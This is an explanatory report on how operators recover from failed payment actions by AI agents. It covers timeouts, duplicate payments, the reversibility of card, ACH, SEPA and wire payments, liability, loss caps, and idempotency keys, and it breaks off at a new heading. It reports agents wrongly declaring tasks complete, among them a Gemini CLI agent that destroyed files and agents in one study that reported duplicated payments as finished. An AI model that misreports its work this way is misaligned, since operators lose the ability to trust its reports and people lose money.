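# Rollback, recovery and state reconstruction as release criteria for AI agents that can trigger financial actions

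## How an AI agent moves money and what can fail

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it call other systems and carry out a task in several steps. When those systems include a bank, a payment processor or a trading venue, the agent can move money through tool calls, which are requests that the software sends for the model and the outside system carries out. If a call fails halfway, the money may have left the account once, left it twice or not moved at all. Rollback, recovery and state reconstruction are the techniques a company uses after such a failure to restore accurate records of its money and a working system. As release criteria, they are conditions the operator must meet before giving the agent more customers, larger sums or less supervision.

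Commercial use has begun on a small scale. Visa and two billing-software firms, BILL and Billtrust, are piloting agents that pay business invoices without a person authenticating the payment (Smith, *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*). In September, the British bank-payment company GoCardless (2026) announced a charity donation that it calls the UK's first account-to-account payment through an AI agent.

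### One invoice, three sets of records

Suppose a company's agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for 12,400 euros. It checks the invoice against the purchase order, looks up the supplier's account number and sends a request to the bank's payment interface. Then the connection drops. After thirty seconds, the software around the model stops waiting and passes the model a timeout error, which doesn't show whether the payment went through.

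Three separate records are now relevant to the invoice. The model's context is the text the model works from: its instructions, the invoice, the calls so far and the replies to them. It contains the timeout message, and it may vanish when the session ends. The software around the model keeps the list of open tasks, the agent's permissions and, in a well-built system, an action ledger, which is a durable log of what the agent intended, sent and had confirmed. The bank's books hold the balances and payment orders, and only they can show for certain whether the 12,400 euros moved. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, similarly separates task ledgers and permissions from "external commitments" such as payments, which the agent does not own once it has made them and which often cannot literally be undone.

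How the three records differ depends on when the fault occurs. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for recovery in tool-using agents, sorts faults by where they occur relative to the change in the outside system. If the connection fails before the request reaches the bank, the ledger shows a payment sent and the bank's books show nothing. If it fails after the debit but before the reply, the bank's books show a payment, the ledger shows an unconfirmed request and the context shows an error. If the software crashes after the reply arrives but before saving it, the restarted agent finds an invoice still marked open that the bank has already settled. A fault can also interrupt the correction, leaving the company unsure whether its refund request went through.

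These failures can happen without an error message. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, an agent that works on a computer's files, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. Its next commands moved each file to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed the files one by one. The agent then listed the old folder, found it empty and declared the stage complete. This check could not detect the loss, because the old folder would be empty whether the files had been moved or destroyed. This is one user's account, from a post that is no longer online, but a payment agent could make the same mistake if it found its queue of outgoing payments empty and marked the invoice as paid.

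*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measures how often agents notice tool failures, using 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated the failure as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the proper format. They also reported nonexistent problems in 26.8% of trials, which makes the 58.8% figure look even weaker.

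An agent can misread even a correct bank reply. Rabobank's *Transaction status of payment initiation* lists five codes: received, accepted and in process, settled on the debtor's account, settled on the creditor's account, and rejected. An agent that takes "received" to mean "paid" closes the invoice when the bank has only started its technical checks. Both settlement codes have the long name AcceptedSettlementCompleted, but one means the money has left the buyer's account and the other means it has reached the supplier's. In a longer list, Rabobank also applies the debtor-side code to a recurring payment that the customer has withdrawn.

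### What the silence can mean

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) distinguishes five states an outside system can be in after a request: absent, committed, late, partial and duplicated. The table applies them to the invoice, on the assumption that nothing in a second attempt marks it as a repeat.

| What happened at the bank | The money now | If the agent sends the payment again | If the agent stops |
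|---|---|---|---|
| Not executed | Still in the account | Supplier receives 12,400 euros, as intended | Invoice stays unpaid |
| Executed, reply lost | 12,400 euros gone | Supplier receives 24,800 euros | Right amount paid, but the ledger shows an open invoice |
| Executed later | Still in the account, about to leave | Supplier receives 24,800 euros once both orders complete | Right amount paid, after a delay |
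| Executed in part (the invoice went out in a batch with others) | Some suppliers have their money | Those suppliers receive it twice | The other suppliers go unpaid |
| Executed twice | 24,800 euros gone | Supplier receives 37,200 euros | Supplier holds 12,400 euros too much |

The agent cannot use a timeout alone to distinguish the first three rows, because a timeout is equally likely whether the bank never got the order, executed it but the reply was lost, or is still processing it. Li calls two hidden states *s* and *s′* observation-equivalent for a response *o* if P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*) and every lookup made before the payment becomes visible returns the same result under both. The agent therefore has to gather new evidence or choose an action that is safe in every case. If the bank's list of recent payments is current, the agent can use it to check whether the payment has been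 executed. It still cannot tell a payment that will never be executed from one that will be executed later, since both are missing from the list for a while. The last row is harder to notice because, in Li's tests, a request that the network delivered twice returned an ordinary success message, which gave the agent no reason to check.

How long it takes to learn a payment's outcome depends on the kind of payment. The UK's Open Banking standard has a pending status for orders that the bank has received but cannot process until it finishes its checks. For instant transfers in euro, the payee's bank must make the money available and confirm this within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. This limit is in Article 5a, which the Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 added to the European Union's credit-transfer rules. If no confirmation arrives in that time, the payer's bank must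 immediately restore the payer's account to its earlier state. In either case, the payer's bank must tell the payer whether the money arrived.

Those duties apply even if the agent loses its connection. An instant payment that reached the bank promptly should have either gone through or been returned by the time the thirty-second timeout expires. But the ten seconds start only when the payer's bank receives the order, so they have not started for a request stuck in an intermediate system. The rule does not cover ordinary transfers. The bank sends its notice to the payer, or to a payment initiation service acting for the payer, so the notice helps the agent only if someone has connected that channel to the agent's software.

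*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) reports that retrying after a timeout risks a duplicate, while not retrying can leave the task unfinished, so a fixed rule does not solve the problem. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found that after the first failed tool call, agents called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and gave up in less than 12%. Whether retrying the invoice payment is safe depends largely on whether the bank accepts an idempotency key, an identifier that lets it recognise a repeated request.

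### The terms of recovery

An external effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent. For the invoice, it is the debit of 12,400 euros and the matching credit to the supplier. Sah and colleagues distinguish the request sent over the network, the change the remote system commits, and the business result the task called for, which here is a supplier paid exactly 12,400 euros. The distinction matters because one request can produce two debits, and two requests can produce only one. An ambiguous outcome is the agent's situation after the timeout, when any of several rows of the table may describe what happened. A duplicate effect is any execution beyond the intended number, and Li still counts a double charge after it has been refunded.

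Reconciliation, which finance departments practised long before agents existed, settles the ambiguity by comparing the action ledger with the bank's records. In *Chapter 3*, on reconciliation, the Central Bank of Ireland expects investment firms to support each reconciliation with third-party statements, so that a firm does not check its books against its own records. Banks increasingly let software check the status of payments. ABN AMRO, for example, offers an interface that shows a client which payments have completed and, for instant payments, when the money reached the beneficiary. Each order needs its own reference so that payments can be matched correctly. If this supplier bills 12,400 euros every month, last month's payment would otherwise look just like this month's.

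State reconstruction is the wider job of rebuilding a correct record of balances, pending and completed actions, and permissions after a failure. Reconciliation may establish that the bank paid the invoice, but reconstruction must also establish how much remains in the account for the next invoice, which other payments were in progress when the connection dropped, and whether the finance manager's one-time approval for 12,400 euros counts as used.

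Here, "rollback" means only returning software, agent state or records to an earlier condition. If the company rolls its agent back to a copy saved just before the payment call, the agent's records will show an unpaid invoice, but the bank's books will not change. This makes a second payment more likely. To get money back, the company needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the earlier one without erasing it. If the supplier was paid 12,400 euros twice, for example, it could transfer 12,400 euros back, and all three payments would stay on the statement. Rollback in any form is rare in the research. Ding and colleagues found a mechanism for it in 27 of the 435 works in their corpus, which they describe as a scoped map and not a census.

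Two more terms come from disaster recovery. Recovery time is how long it takes after a failure until the company has a correct account again and can safely let the agent continue. The other term is the recovery point objective, which NIST's *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines as "the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage." Suppose the agent sent a payment at 14:32, the software crashed at 14:40 and the last copy of the ledger dates from 14:00. The restored ledger would look complete but have no record of the payment. Losing an hour of data may be tolerable in a system that drafts emails, but a payment ledger must be recoverable up to the last request sent, so the software must save each entry before sending the request.

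### Exposure, authority and release criteria

An agent's exposure is how many customers and transactions, and how much money, its actions can affect. Its authority is which actions it may take, up to what limits and with how much human approval. For example, the company might let its agent pay invoices up to 15,000 euros without approval. That limit is part of the agent's authority, while the number of suppliers it starts with, which could be one or four thousand, is part of its exposure.

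The two early deployments differ in the agent's authority and its exposure. In the GoCardless donation, the agent offers a fixed choice of 5, 10 or 15 pounds a month and donors enter their own bank details, so it has little authority, but anyone who visits the web page can use it. The agent in the Visa pilot has more authority because it completes card payments by itself, within controls tied to the buyer's approved payment instruction. Its exposure is narrower, as The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments* describes live transactions only between participating buyers and suppliers.

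The distinction matters because failures cluster. One lost reply puts 12,400 euros in doubt, while a bank outage that loses 200 replies for invoices of that size puts 2.48 million euros in doubt within minutes, even though the agent's permissions for each invoice haven't changed. Limits enforced outside the agent help. Article 5a also entitles bank customers to cap instant transfers, per transaction or per day, and obliges the bank to refuse an order that would exceed the cap. A daily cap of 15,000 euros stops a second payment of 12,400 euros on the same day, even if the agent's own records are wrong, whereas the same cap per transaction lets it through.

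A release criterion is a condition that the operator must show is met before increasing the agent's exposure or authority. For example, the invoice agent might need approval for any payment above 10,000 euros until it has completed 500 tests in which the connection drops after the debit, with no duplicate payments and every invoice reconciled within fifteen minutes. The numbers are invented, but the criterion specifies the increase in authority, the failure to test and the result to measure. A company that releases its agent in stages can set a different criterion for each stage.

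### Why a high success rate settles little

The usual measure of an agent is the share of tasks it completes when nothing goes wrong. To find out how much this reveals about recovery, Sah and colleagues ran each task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with the reply lost after the outside system had made the change. Over 2,880 such pairs, the agents completed 2,406 normal runs (83.54%). The faulted run also succeeded in only 1,124 of those 2,406 pairs, a conditional recovery rate of 46.72%. This rate excludes pairs in which the normal run failed, so tasks the agent could not do anyway don't count as failures of recovery.

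Their wire-transfer task resembles the invoice case. Under a simple retry rule, the agents completed all 80 normal runs but made the transfer twice in 35% of the runs with faults, a failure that testing without faults would not have revealed.

These figures need some care because the main study used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, and its simple retry rule re-sent failed calls up to three times regardless of how the model might have responded to the error. Tests on newer commercial models reproduced the gap between normal and faulted runs, but Li's larger study, with 25,930 episodes and nine recent models, gives a more favourable picture of strong models in this situation. When the reply was lost and a lookup could reveal what had happened, frontier models instructed to act exactly once duplicated a write in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still in progress,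 the same models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. Better models therefore close part of the gap, but how much depends on which row of the table applies, and a success rate from normal runs cannot show that.

The problem is also hard to notice in ordinary operation, because lost replies are rare. If one reply in a thousand goes missing and the agent then pays twice 35% of the time, 10,000 invoices of 12,400 euros each would lead to three or four double payments. Roughly 43,000 euros would be sent in error, but the success rate would drop by less than 0.05 percentage points. A trial of 500 invoices would probably not contain any lost replies. The operator can't rely on the agent to flag the mistake either. In 90% of the episodes in which Li's agents duplicated an effect, they reported the task as completed.

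## Which financial actions can be reversed

Whether a company can undo a mistaken payment depends on how and when the agent sent the money, and often on whether the recipient cooperates. The company can stop a payment by cancelling the order before the bank executes it. Once the money has moved, every remedy is a compensating action, which can also fail. The table covers the actions an agent is most likely to have access to. The chargeback limits are Visa's, and other card networks set their own.

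| Action | Who can undo it | Time limit | Whose agreement it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the company's own ledger | The company | None in payment rules | Nobody outside the company |
| Card authorisation, before capture | The merchant | Until capture, or until the hold expires | Nobody else |
| Captured card payment, by refund | The merchant | Set by the merchant's policy and consumer law | The merchant |
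| Captured card payment, by chargeback | The cardholder, through the card issuer | Usually 120 days, for some disputes 75 | Not the merchant's, but the merchant can contest it |
| US ACH payment, by reversal | The sender or its bank | Five banking days after settlement | Not the recipient's, but the recipient's bank may return it |
| US ACH payment, by later request | The sender's bank | Answer due in ten banking days | The recipient's bank |
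| SEPA credit transfer | The payer, through its bank | 13 months after the debit; answer due in 15 banking business days | The recipient |
| SEPA instant transfer | The payer, through its bank | No practical time to cancel; afterwards only a request | The recipient |
| US wire | The sender, through its bank | Freely only until the bank accepts the order | After that, the banks involved |
| Securities order | The investor | Until it executes | Nobody |
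| Executed US stock trade | The exchange, if the price was clearly wrong | Request normally due within 30 minutes | The exchange |
| Settled trade | Nobody; the investor can make an opposite trade | None | A new buyer or seller, at the new price |
| Blockchain transfer | Nobody, once confirmed | None | The recipient, who can send it back |

### Ledger entries and card payments

Mistakes that stay inside the company's own books are the easiest to undo. If an agent credits the wrong customer's balance, the company posts an opposite entry and leaves the original visible. This works until the customer withdraws the money, after which the company has to recover it from an account it doesn't control.

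A card payment has two stages. At authorisation the card issuer places a hold on the money, and at capture the merchant collects it. A merchant that has authorised a payment twice can release one hold before capture, and the customer loses only the temporary use of the money. But the merchant's software needs a record of the surplus hold to release it. If the software crashed before recording the authorisation, the hold stays until it expires.

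After capture, the merchant can refund the payment, or the cardholder can ask the issuer for a chargeback, which takes the money back through the merchant's bank. Seamless Chex, a payments vendor, lists chargeback windows of 75 to 120 days for authorisation and processing errors and 120 days for fraud and consumer disputes, with 30 days for the merchant to respond. Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide* also gives a general maximum of 120 days, counted from the transaction or the expected delivery. Counting from delivery can make the window much longer. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, a bulletin on the 2021 rules, gave a customer of an insolvent merchant 120 days from the last expected delivery date, up to 540 days after the payment was processed.

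Chargebacks protect a company whose agent buys by card, but they don't help a merchant whose customer-service agent refunds the same purchase twice. The cardholder has the extra money and no reason to dispute anything, so the merchant may need to recover the second refund another way.

### US bank payments

The Automated Clearing House (ACH) is the US network that carries most payroll and many supplier payments. Nacha, the association that sets ACH rules, permits a reversal for a duplicate, a wrong recipient, a wrong amount, certain wrong dates and some payroll errors, according to its *Reversals and Enforcement*. The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of the original settlement. The sender must notify the recipient but doesn't need the recipient's authorisation, as Stockman Bank's *Reversals* explains.

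Guides differ on a second deadline. Stockman Bank and Increase's *ACH Reversals* require the sender to act within 24 hours of discovering the error. Macha, a US payments association, applies this deadline only to reversals of whole files, not single entries. An operator can comply with either version by designing the system to send every reversal within 24 hours of discovering the error.

Even a timely reversal may not bring the money back. Increase describes reversals as regular transfers, which the other bank can return. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the recipient's bank has no obligation to process a reversal and may return it for insufficient funds. The Clearing House (2021) answered a question about a company that sent duplicate credits by mistake and tried to reverse one, but had the reversal returned because the recipient's account was short. The company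 could try again, but only within the original five banking days.

A missing record is not a permitted reason for reversing a payment, so software that automatically reversed every payment it could not match could make improper reversals. The recipient's bank may return an improper reversal within 60 days for a consumer account, or by the second banking day for a business account. Nacha can also treat wilful or reckless misuse as an egregious violation if it involves at least 500 entries, or several entries totalling at least $500,000. The most serious class of violation carries fines of up to $500,000 per occurrence. An agent stuck in a loop could quickly send 500 entries, although a software fault would not by itself prove recklessness.

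After the five days have passed, Nacha's rules still let the sender's bank request a return for any reason, provided it indemnifies the recipient's bank (*Risk Management Topics*, 2024). The recipient's bank may refuse, but since 1 April 2025 it has had to answer within ten banking days (*ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024*, 2024).

The five-banking-day window for reversing an ACH payment runs whether or not the company has noticed its mistake. Li's agents usually reported a duplicated action as a completed task, so the company has to find the duplicate by reconciliation. If a month has 21 banking days and duplicates are spread evenly, a company that reconciles only at month-end would find about three in four of them too late to reverse. A release criterion for ACH payments should therefore require the operator to detect and reverse a duplicate well within five banking days.

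A wire is a single transfer between banks, often of a large amount. US wires fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in much the same form. The sender can cancel freely only if its bank receives the notice in time to act on it before accepting the order. After the recipient's bank has accepted, section 4A-211 generally requires that bank's agreement to cancel. It also limits cancellation to an unauthorised order, a duplicate, a wrong recipient or an excessive amount. The recipient's bank may then recover the money from the recipient as far as the law on mistaken payments permits, but it has little reason to agree to the cancellation if the recipient has already spent the money.

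### Transfers in euro

Suppose the agent paid the invoice for 12,400 euros twice by SEPA credit transfer, the standard bank transfer in the Single Euro Payments Area. The company can ask for the second payment back under the European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook 2025 Version 1.0* (2024). The company gives its bank a reason for the request. The bank checks that the debit is no more than 13 months old and warns that recovery is not guaranteed. The supplier's bank then asks the supplier to return the money.

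If the supplier agrees, its bank debits the account and returns the money, and it may charge the company's bank a fee. If the supplier refuses, the procedure ends. If the supplier doesn't reply within 15 banking business days, its bank must send a refusal on its behalf. Recovering a duplicate payment in Europe can therefore depend on the supplier answering a letter from its bank, whereas a US company could reverse the payment without asking the recipient. The scheme has a separate recall procedure between banks for cases such as duplicate sending and fraud. The European Payments Council has since listed version 1.1 of the rulebook.

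Instant transfers leave almost no time to cancel, though they show sooner whether a payment went through. They also run at any hour of any day, as Payment Expert's *SEPA Instant payments* (2026) explains, so the recipient may spend a duplicate sent on Saturday night before anyone at the company sees it. The European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SEPA Credit Transfer and SEPA Instant Credit Transfer* (2025) covers recalls and payers' requests for both kinds of transfer, but a mistaken instant payment is harder to correct because the recipient can already use the money when the company asks for it back.

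### Trades and blockchain transfers

An investor can cancel a stock order until it executes, after which both sides are bound by the trade. US exchanges can break trades at clearly erroneous prices, but the test is mainly how far the price was from the market price, so a duplicate purchase at the going price would not ordinarily qualify. US stock trades settle one business day later, leaving the company with surplus shares that it has to sell. If the agent bought 1,000 shares too many at $50 and the price has fallen to $49, the correction costs $1,000 plus trading costs. The sale could also yield a profit if the price has risen, so the cost of a trading error is harder to estimate in advance than that of a duplicate invoice.

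No operator can reverse a confirmed transfer on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum. The sender can sometimes replace an unconfirmed transfer by offering a higher fee for a competing one. The issuers of some dollar-backed tokens can freeze tokens at an address, which keeps the recipient from spending them but doesn't by itself return them.

### Twelve classes of action

A company with many agents needs a shorter description of risk than a table of payment rules. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes one as part of a standard document on what an agent may do and how well its operator has tested it. The September working draft, from a group led by the non-profit MLCommons, sorts actions into twelve classes by reversibility and consequence.

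| Class | Examples | Reversibility in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse | Score a case, reconcile in memory | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, code, draft filings | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend | Escalate or prioritise a case | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
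| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, put a hold on funds, make a trade that can still be cancelled | Partly reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire, execute a payment | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
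| A12 Delegate | Create sub-agents, grant credentials | Amplifying |

The "irreversible" rating for class A9 fits a confirmed blockchain transfer and nearly fits an accepted wire. It fits a SEPA transfer less well, because the company has 13 months to ask for the money back, though the recipient decides whether to return it. It fits an ACH duplicate poorly, because the sender can reverse it within five banking days without the recipient's consent, and it fits a card purchase even worse. None of these remedies erases the original payment, but if that made a payment irreversible, a corrected entry in the company's own ledger would be irreversible too. The label would then no longer distinguish between actions.

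An action's class can also change over time. A stock order belongs to A8 while it can still be cancelled, but once the cancel window closes, it has moved funds. The window can close while the agent is waiting for a reply that never arrives.

The rating is a sensible default for deciding when an agent needs approval, because operators can't know in advance whether a recipient will cooperate and may miss the deadline for reversing the payment. It is too coarse to estimate likely loss, since it puts a card purchase and a Bitcoin transfer in the same category. In the draft, Hsu and colleagues also record a "reversibility profile" alongside the agent's level of autonomy, covering whether an action can be undone without a heavy penalty. An operator could use this profile to state the payment type, the accepted reasons for reversal, the deadline and the consent required.

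The classes also apply to groups of agents. If one agent retrieves account data, another prepares a payment and a third submits it, the group can move funds even though no single agent can. Under the draft, the group's combined class would be recorded and the whole system would be tested.

### Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions

If the money isn't recovered, who bears the loss under US law depends largely on whether the payment was authorised. A payment can count as authorised even when the agent did something its user never wanted.

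Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, a site that republishes law-firm commentary, a consumer who gives an agent credentials to make payments is presumed to have authorised its transfers, including those beyond the agreed scope, unless the consumer has told the bank that the agent's permission is withdrawn. For consumer credit cards, the test under Regulation Z is whether whoever initiated the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority is a broad standard that arguably covers an agent that exceeds its real instructions.

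According to another alert on Mondaq, consumer liability is typically limited to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, if the consumer gives the bank adequate notice. These limits apply to unauthorised payments, so the consumer can't rely on them if the law treats the agent's purchase as authorised, however bad the purchase was.

Credit-card users can also use Regulation Z to dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that were not delivered as agreed. The issuer credits the account after a reasonable investigation, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. The merchant may struggle to defend itself because chargeback rules require evidence that the payment was properly authorised and authenticated, and there is not yet an accepted form of proof for purchases by agents.

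Businesses have less protection. Article 4A lets a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment order even if nobody authorised it. An agent with valid credentials will normally pass the check. Section 4A-205 can shift the loss from an erroneous order, including a duplicate, to the bank if the two sides had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, the customer followed it, and the bank would have detected the error if it had also followed it. Without such a procedure, a company that paid an invoice twice has to seek repayment from the supplier.

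Lawyers say the law is unsettled on disputes between a user and the company that provides the agent. The first alert on Mondaq describes a hypothetical agent that books a connecting flight within the user's stated limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition, and the provider could answer that the agent followed every instruction. Statutes don't settle this, and the second alert on Mondaq notes that courts have yet to apply the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. The outcome would depend on what the user asked for, what the agent did with the request and which records survive, so an action ledger matters as evidence as well as for recovery.

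Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless it suspects the payer of fraud. The payer has up to 13 months to report the payment. The payer may have to bear up to 50 euros of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument, and the whole loss if the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Businesses can contract out of some of these protections.

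The directive contains no special rule for AI agents. If an agent exceeds its instructions, the parties would have to argue over whether the user's consent to the agent covers that payment. The rule is clearer when the account number is wrong. If the bank used the number it received, it has executed the payment correctly and only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

### Limiting the loss in advance

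When reversal is unreliable, the operator can limit how much the agent can lose. Hsu and colleagues list controls to build into an agent's tools, including caps on the value, volume and speed of transactions, credentials that expire, and dual control, which requires a second approval.

A daily cap has to count every request sent, including those whose outcome is unknown. If the software counts only confirmed payments, an agent whose confirmations keep getting lost can send the same 12,400 euros repeatedly without reaching the cap. The cap limits only the daily loss. With a daily cap *C*, a balance *B* that nobody tops up, and *d* days before someone notices, the most the agent can lose is the smaller of *B* and *C* × *d*. At 15,000 euros a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for three days puts 45,000 euros at risk. If the agent can draw only on a prefunded account holding 30,000 euros, the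 maximum loss is 30,000 euros. This limit holds only if the bank allows no overdraft and no other software refills the account automatically.

A list of approved payees keeps the agent from paying a stranger, but it doesn't stop a duplicate payment to a regular supplier. The list still makes recovery more likely, since a supplier that expects further business can return the money or deduct it from next month's invoice.

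A holding period delays payment so that someone can cancel it before the money is sent, when it would be hard to recover. A company might let its agent queue invoices at noon and have separate software compare the queue with the ledger before releasing the payments at four. This delay suits invoices due in 30 days but not purchases that must complete at once. The check also won't catch a duplicate if the software uses the same faulty record as the agent.

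Escrow and collateral make recovery less dependent on the recipient's goodwill. In escrow, a third party holds the payment until agreed conditions are met. Collateral is an asset that the agent's provider puts up and loses if a covered failure occurs. Both require someone to decide whether the task failed.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol called the Agentic Risk Standard, which combines escrow, collateral and insurance. Its premise is that better models make failures less likely but don't compensate anyone for those that remain. Under the standard, the user and the agent's provider first sign an agreement that sets the task, the fee, the deadlines and the test for success.

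For a task such as writing a report, the user risks only the fee, which stays in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work. Exchanging currency is riskier because the agent needs the user's own money, called the principal, before anyone can judge the result. An underwriter can insure the principal for a premium and require collateral from the provider. In the paper's example, a user who wants to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars agrees to a $2 fee. The underwriter charges a 20-cent premium and requires $1 in collateral from the provider. If a covered failure causes a loss, the underwriter pays it up to the policy limit, and the provider may forfeit the collateral.

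The rule for releasing the principal fits in one line:

release = *A* ∧ (*U* ∨ *H*) ∧ (*cover* ∨ *override*)

Here *A* is the signature of the user's assistant agent, *U* is the underwriter's approval and *H* is the user's own signature. When a person deals with the provider directly, *A* is treated as given. If the task is insured, the assistant and the underwriter can release the money without *H*, because the user has already agreed to pay the premium. If the user declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, nobody reimburses a loss of principal, and the user must explicitly accept the whole risk before the task can continue.

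To see how the incentives interact, Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 transactions. For a principal *M* and an estimated failure probability *p̂*, the underwriter sets

collateral = σ(*p̂*) × *M*

premium = *p̂* × (1 − σ(*p̂*)) × *M* × (1 + λ)

The function σ rises from near 0 to near 1 as the estimated risk passes a chosen midpoint, so riskier providers must put up more money. The loading factor λ is the underwriter's margin for costs, capital and profit. If the 12,400-euro invoice had an estimated failure probability of 15%, the midpoint, the provider would post 6,200 euros and the premium before loading would be 930 euros. No company would pay that to insure an ordinary invoice. The premium is high because the simulated failure probabilities average 15%, which was chosen to test the mechanism and not calibrated to real payments.

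With no loading and perfect risk estimates, users bought cover in 44.6% of transactions and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended with a deficit of 1,412. At a loading of 0.1, the underwriter finished with 3,419. At a loading of 1, which doubled the premium, users bought cover in 12.6% of transactions and their average loss fell by 24%. These reductions overstate the benefit to users because the losses exclude the premiums they paid.

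The simulation was also run with a range of errors in the underwriter's estimates. When the underwriter missed every risky transaction but raised no false alarms, cheap premiums drew in 82% of users, and its deficit reached 67,483. User losses fell most in this part of the sweep, by up to 91%. However, the simulation counts every covered user as fully reimbursed even after the underwriter runs out of money, so real users could not count on that protection. The effect on the number of failures is also unclear, because the paper gives about 19% as the highest reduction in this sweep but then reports 40% to 42% for other settings.

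The standard doesn't prescribe how to calculate risk, and Hua and colleagues call risk modelling the bottleneck. Underwriters would need failure rates under realistic conditions, including rates for rare and severe failures, and these can change with the task and the tools. Harms such as a privacy breach or a defamatory message have no agreed price. Providers may also behave strategically once they know the rules for collateral and claims. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Chandler Fang, founder of the start-up t54 and a co-author, as calling the paper a "first step".

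The published sequence of states also has no step for an agent that doesn't know whether its payment went through, though the agreement can set a deadline. After the principal is released, the provider's agent must submit evidence, such as a bank receipt, before the evaluator can rule on the outcome. An agent whose connection dropped before the bank's reply arrived has no receipt to submit. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for clearing transactions between agents, would add a layer beneath standards of this kind to grade the admissibility of evidence before issuing settlement instructions. Someone would still have to obtain that evidence from the bank before the underwriter could pay a claim.

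## Retrying a payment without paying twice

A company can't count on getting a duplicate payment back, so it needs a way to retry a request without paying twice. The timeout doesn't show whether the bank never received the 12,400-euro order, has already paid it or will pay it later.

Amazon Web Services' *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes performing an action at most once or at least once as relatively simple. But an agent that sends a payment request only once may leave the supplier unpaid, and one that keeps resending it until it gets a confirmation may pay the supplier twice.

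Like a missing response, an error message can leave it unclear whether a payment went through. In a test from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an agent had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers on Venmo, a payment app. The first payment went through, but the tool returned a server error (code 500). In one run, the agent looked up its payments, found the $200 and moved on to the next coworker. In another, it paid the first coworker again before checking. The extra $200 emptied the Venmo balance, so the last coworker's money came from the user's card. The task's evaluator missed the duplicate because it checked only who had received money and whether each payment was $200.

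### What an idempotency key does

An idempotency key lets software repeat a payment request when the outcome of the first is unknown. The client creates the key, usually a long random string, and sends it with the payment. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment processor saves its response under that key once it has begun executing the request. If the same key arrives again with the same parameters, Stripe returns the saved response and does not charge again. If the parameters differ, it returns an error. An agent that retries a 12,400 euro payment with the same key but changes the amount to 12,040 therefore gets an error, and no second payment is made.

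The reply to a repeated request may not show whether the payment went through. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* explains that a 409 error can mean the first request is still executing. The client should then wait and retry with the same key, since a new key could start a second payment. A 500 error leaves the outcome unknown. In version 1 of Stripe's interface, Stripe saves the error as the response, so a retry with the same key is safe but returns the same 500. The client then has to look up the payment or wait for a webhook, an automatic message that Stripe sends when a payment's status changes. In version 2, a retry makes Stripe try to finish the failed work and return an updated result.

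Keys also expire, after periods that vary widely:

| Provider | How long a key protects a request |
|---|---|
| Chargebee | 30 minutes |
| Stripe, version 1 | At least 24 hours |
| Elements | 72 hours |
| Stripe, version 2 | 30 days |

The figure for the billing company comes from Chargebee's *Idempotent requests*, and the 72 hours from Elements' *Idempotent Requests*. Once a key is no longer stored, the processor can treat a repeat as a new payment. Stripe therefore tells version 1 clients to stop retrying 24 hours after the original request, and to use neither the old key nor a new one until they have found out what happened to that request.

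*The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) states that the longest possible delay between two attempts must fit within the key's lifetime. Suppose a payment times out at 17:00 on Friday and the agent needs a manager's approval to retry, which arrives at 9:00 on Monday. The gap is 64 hours, so a 72-hour key still protects the payment, but a 24-hour key may not. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft standard for these keys lets the server set their lifetime and gives clients no method for checking that their retries fit within it. A company can do the calculation itself, but it has to include every delay in its system, such as approval queues and restarts after a crash.

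### How an agent defeats its own key

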